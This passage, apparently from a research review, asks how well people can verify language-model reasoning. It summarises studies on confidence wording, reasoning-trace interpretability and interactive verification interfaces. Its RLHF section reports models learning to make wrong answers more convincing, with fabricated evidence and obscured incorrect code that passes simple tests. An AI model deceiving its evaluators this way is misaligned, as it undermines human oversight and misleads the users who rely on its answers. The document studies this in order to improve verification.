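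The first experiment used the explanations that the models normally gave. The researchers used AUC, where guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants averaged between 0.59 and 0.60, depending on the model. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, but participants couldn't see these probabilities.

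The second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how confident it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations, for example, had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

People had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, which means the results were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it didn't. But the long explanations didn't help people recognise wrong answers. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data moderately favoured no difference.

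Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's own confidence, tentative for doubtful answers and firm for likely ones. With these responses, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, though. A person without expertise may learn that an answer is doubtful and still not know which of the others is right.

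Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had limited ability to check the explanations. The experiment also varied the length of the explanations, not their coherence. But restoring a missing step makes an explanation longer, so people might trust a coherent version partly because of its length.

### Training for approval can hide mistakes

Models can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people are likely to approve of. The reward is usually a second model's prediction of people's approval.

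In one task, a language model answered questions about a passage and argued for its answers. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built for this task and another with a general model of people's preferences between chatbot responses. Thirty-five people judged the answers and had three minutes for each. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in that time.

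The other task was to write computer programs. The researchers replaced human feedback with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because they had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it.

The table shows how often people accepted the model's responses to questions it got wrong both before and after training. The last column shows the change in how often people approved of the model's responses overall.

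| Task and reward | Wrong responses accepted before training | Wrong responses accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The share of correct responses barely increased in any of the three cases. People didn't become less careful, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

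Wen and colleagues read the arguments to find out why people accepted them. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. In one case it argued for choice A at the start and choice B at the end, which made the problem easy to notice. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their logical errors were subtler.

Consistency was only one of several changes, so it may not account for most of the effect. The trained model also invented more convincing evidence. In one argument about open-access journals, which are free to read, it made up figures for the economic benefits, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The researchers didn't measure how much each change contributed.

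The programs show that a response can become more convincing without becoming easier to read. The trained model's incorrect programs had a more complicated structure and fewer separate functions. People found the code harder to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the incorrect programs often passed.

The reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seems to be the cause. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong responses misled people far less often. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, and readers with more time might have caught more mistakes.

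### Why polishing a wrong explanation can make it worse

If a visible contradiction warns readers that something is wrong, removing it without correcting the answer removes the warning. This could happen with the eight-claim solution to the problem about points on a line. Claim 6 gives the equation −3/2 = (q + 5)/11, and claim 7 wrongly concludes that q = −16.5. A reader who substitutes −16.5 into the equation gets about −1.05 on the right-hand side instead of −1.5, and so discovers the mistake.

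Suppose an editor tries to make the solution consistent by changing (q + 5)/11 to q/11 in claims 5 and 6. Claim 7 now follows from claim 6, but claim 8 still gives the wrong total, −8.5. The mistake has moved to claim 5, which now ignores the −5 in the point (2, −5). A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the one before will miss it. The reader has to compare claim 5 with the question to find it.

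Filtering, by contrast, removes a doubtful claim together with everything that depends on it. If it deletes claims 7 and 8, the contradiction disappears, but so does the wrong answer, and the reader can see that the solution isn't finished.

But a filter sometimes keeps a false claim, and the tidier text around it might make readers more likely to accept it. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect contradictions and highlight them for the reader. A filter could similarly mark doubtful claims and the steps that rely on them instead of removing them.

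### Are the traces that people prefer also best for training models?

Explanations for people and traces for training models may need different qualities. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four types of trace for questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time:

- The original traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.
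- Summaries of those traces, in fewer than 100 words.
- Explanations that a language model wrote after seeing the trace and the answer.
- Correct traces that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts.

They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each type of trace. They also recruited 100 people to rate the traces, 25 for each type, although the paper gives the total as 125 in one place. Each person read five examples and rated statements about them from 1 to 5.

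| Type of trace | "I could follow each step" | No major gaps or missing steps | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original R1 traces | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Program-generated traces | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but the decimals suggest that they are averages.)

The R1 traces got the lowest ratings for interpretability, but training on them produced the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The program-generated traces got the highest ratings overall but were among the least effective for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users.

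The ratings for missing steps come closest to measuring coherence, but they may reflect how easy the text was to read. People thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the full traces, even though a summary of fewer than 100 words is unlikely to supply steps that the full trace left out. Readers may have lost track of the supporting steps in the longer text.

The study doesn't show that people would make better decisions with the traces they preferred, because participants didn't have to find errors. Kim and colleagues found that people gave similar ratings to justifications for right and wrong answers, so high ratings alone are weak evidence that an explanation is useful. The questions also usually required only one or two facts, so the results may not apply to longer arguments.

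### Showing how the steps connect

Another way to help readers is to present the same reasoning more clearly. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), using four- to seven-step solutions to GSM8K word problems. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, who each saw ten solutions in one of four formats.

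The first format was ordinary text. The second divided the text into steps that readers could move through one at a time, and the third presented the steps as lines of simplified computer code. The fourth was a graph, much like a deducibility graph, in which points stood for quantities and lines showed the operations connecting them. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, identified the faulty step.

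| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People made significantly better judgements with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text, and they were also better at finding the faulty step. The differences in time between pairs of formats weren't significant.

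The advantage may not come from showing the connections, because the graph wasn't significantly better than the other interactive formats. All three also added a summary of the problem, consistent colours for the quantities, and a layout that kept the question in view, any of which could have helped. To isolate the effect of the connections, researchers would need to compare the graph with an otherwise identical display without the lines.

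Nine of the ten solutions that each person saw were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. The figures for finding the faulty step are more informative, since a person can't do well on that task by giving the same verdict every time. The study also provides little evidence on whether the displays stop people from rejecting correct solutions.

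Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats for missing steps or for any of the other eight types of error. But each person saw only one example of each type, which gave about 31 judgements per format, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

The paper also reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12, for three different measures: correct judgements, finding the faulty step, and time. At least some of these figures are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons between formats have different values, and the main differences in accuracy are large enough to be worth testing again.

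*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes an interface that also lets readers correct the reasoning. A language model labels the parts of a solution as goals, premises or results, and lists the earlier parts each one relies on. Readers can click on a part to highlight everything it depends on. If they find a mistake, they can comment on that part, and the model keeps everything before it and rewrites the solution from there.

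In the worked example, clicking on claim 8 would highlight claims 4 and 7, and then the claims those depend on. The interface shows these connections as a graph, but when a reader corrects a claim, the model rewrites every claim after it. A reader who corrected claim 7 could keep claims 1 to 6, but correcting claim 2 would make the model rewrite claims 5 and 6 as well, although neither depends on claim 2.

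The links could also mislead readers, because the model that writes the solution also writes the links. If it failed to list claim 2 as support for claim 3, a reader tracing the argument might overlook claim 2. Schröppel reports that people found the linked format significantly more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text. These opinions don't establish that the format helped people catch more mistakes.

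### Has anyone tested the effect of coherence on its own?

None of these studies deliberately varied coherence while holding accuracy fixed. Kim and colleagues came closest by comparing contradictory and consistent explanations of wrong answers, but they didn't control which explanations contained contradictions. Zhou and colleagues changed only the format in which people saw the reasoning.

Researchers could directly test whether coherent explanations help readers by giving some people a complete solution and others the same solution with one supporting step replaced by a true but irrelevant statement of equal length. They could do this with both sound solutions and solutions that contain a mistake in a different step. If coherence helps people check reasoning, those who see the complete versions should accept more of the sound solutions and find more of the mistakes. If it only makes reasoning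 more persuasive, they should accept more of both the sound and the flawed solutions.
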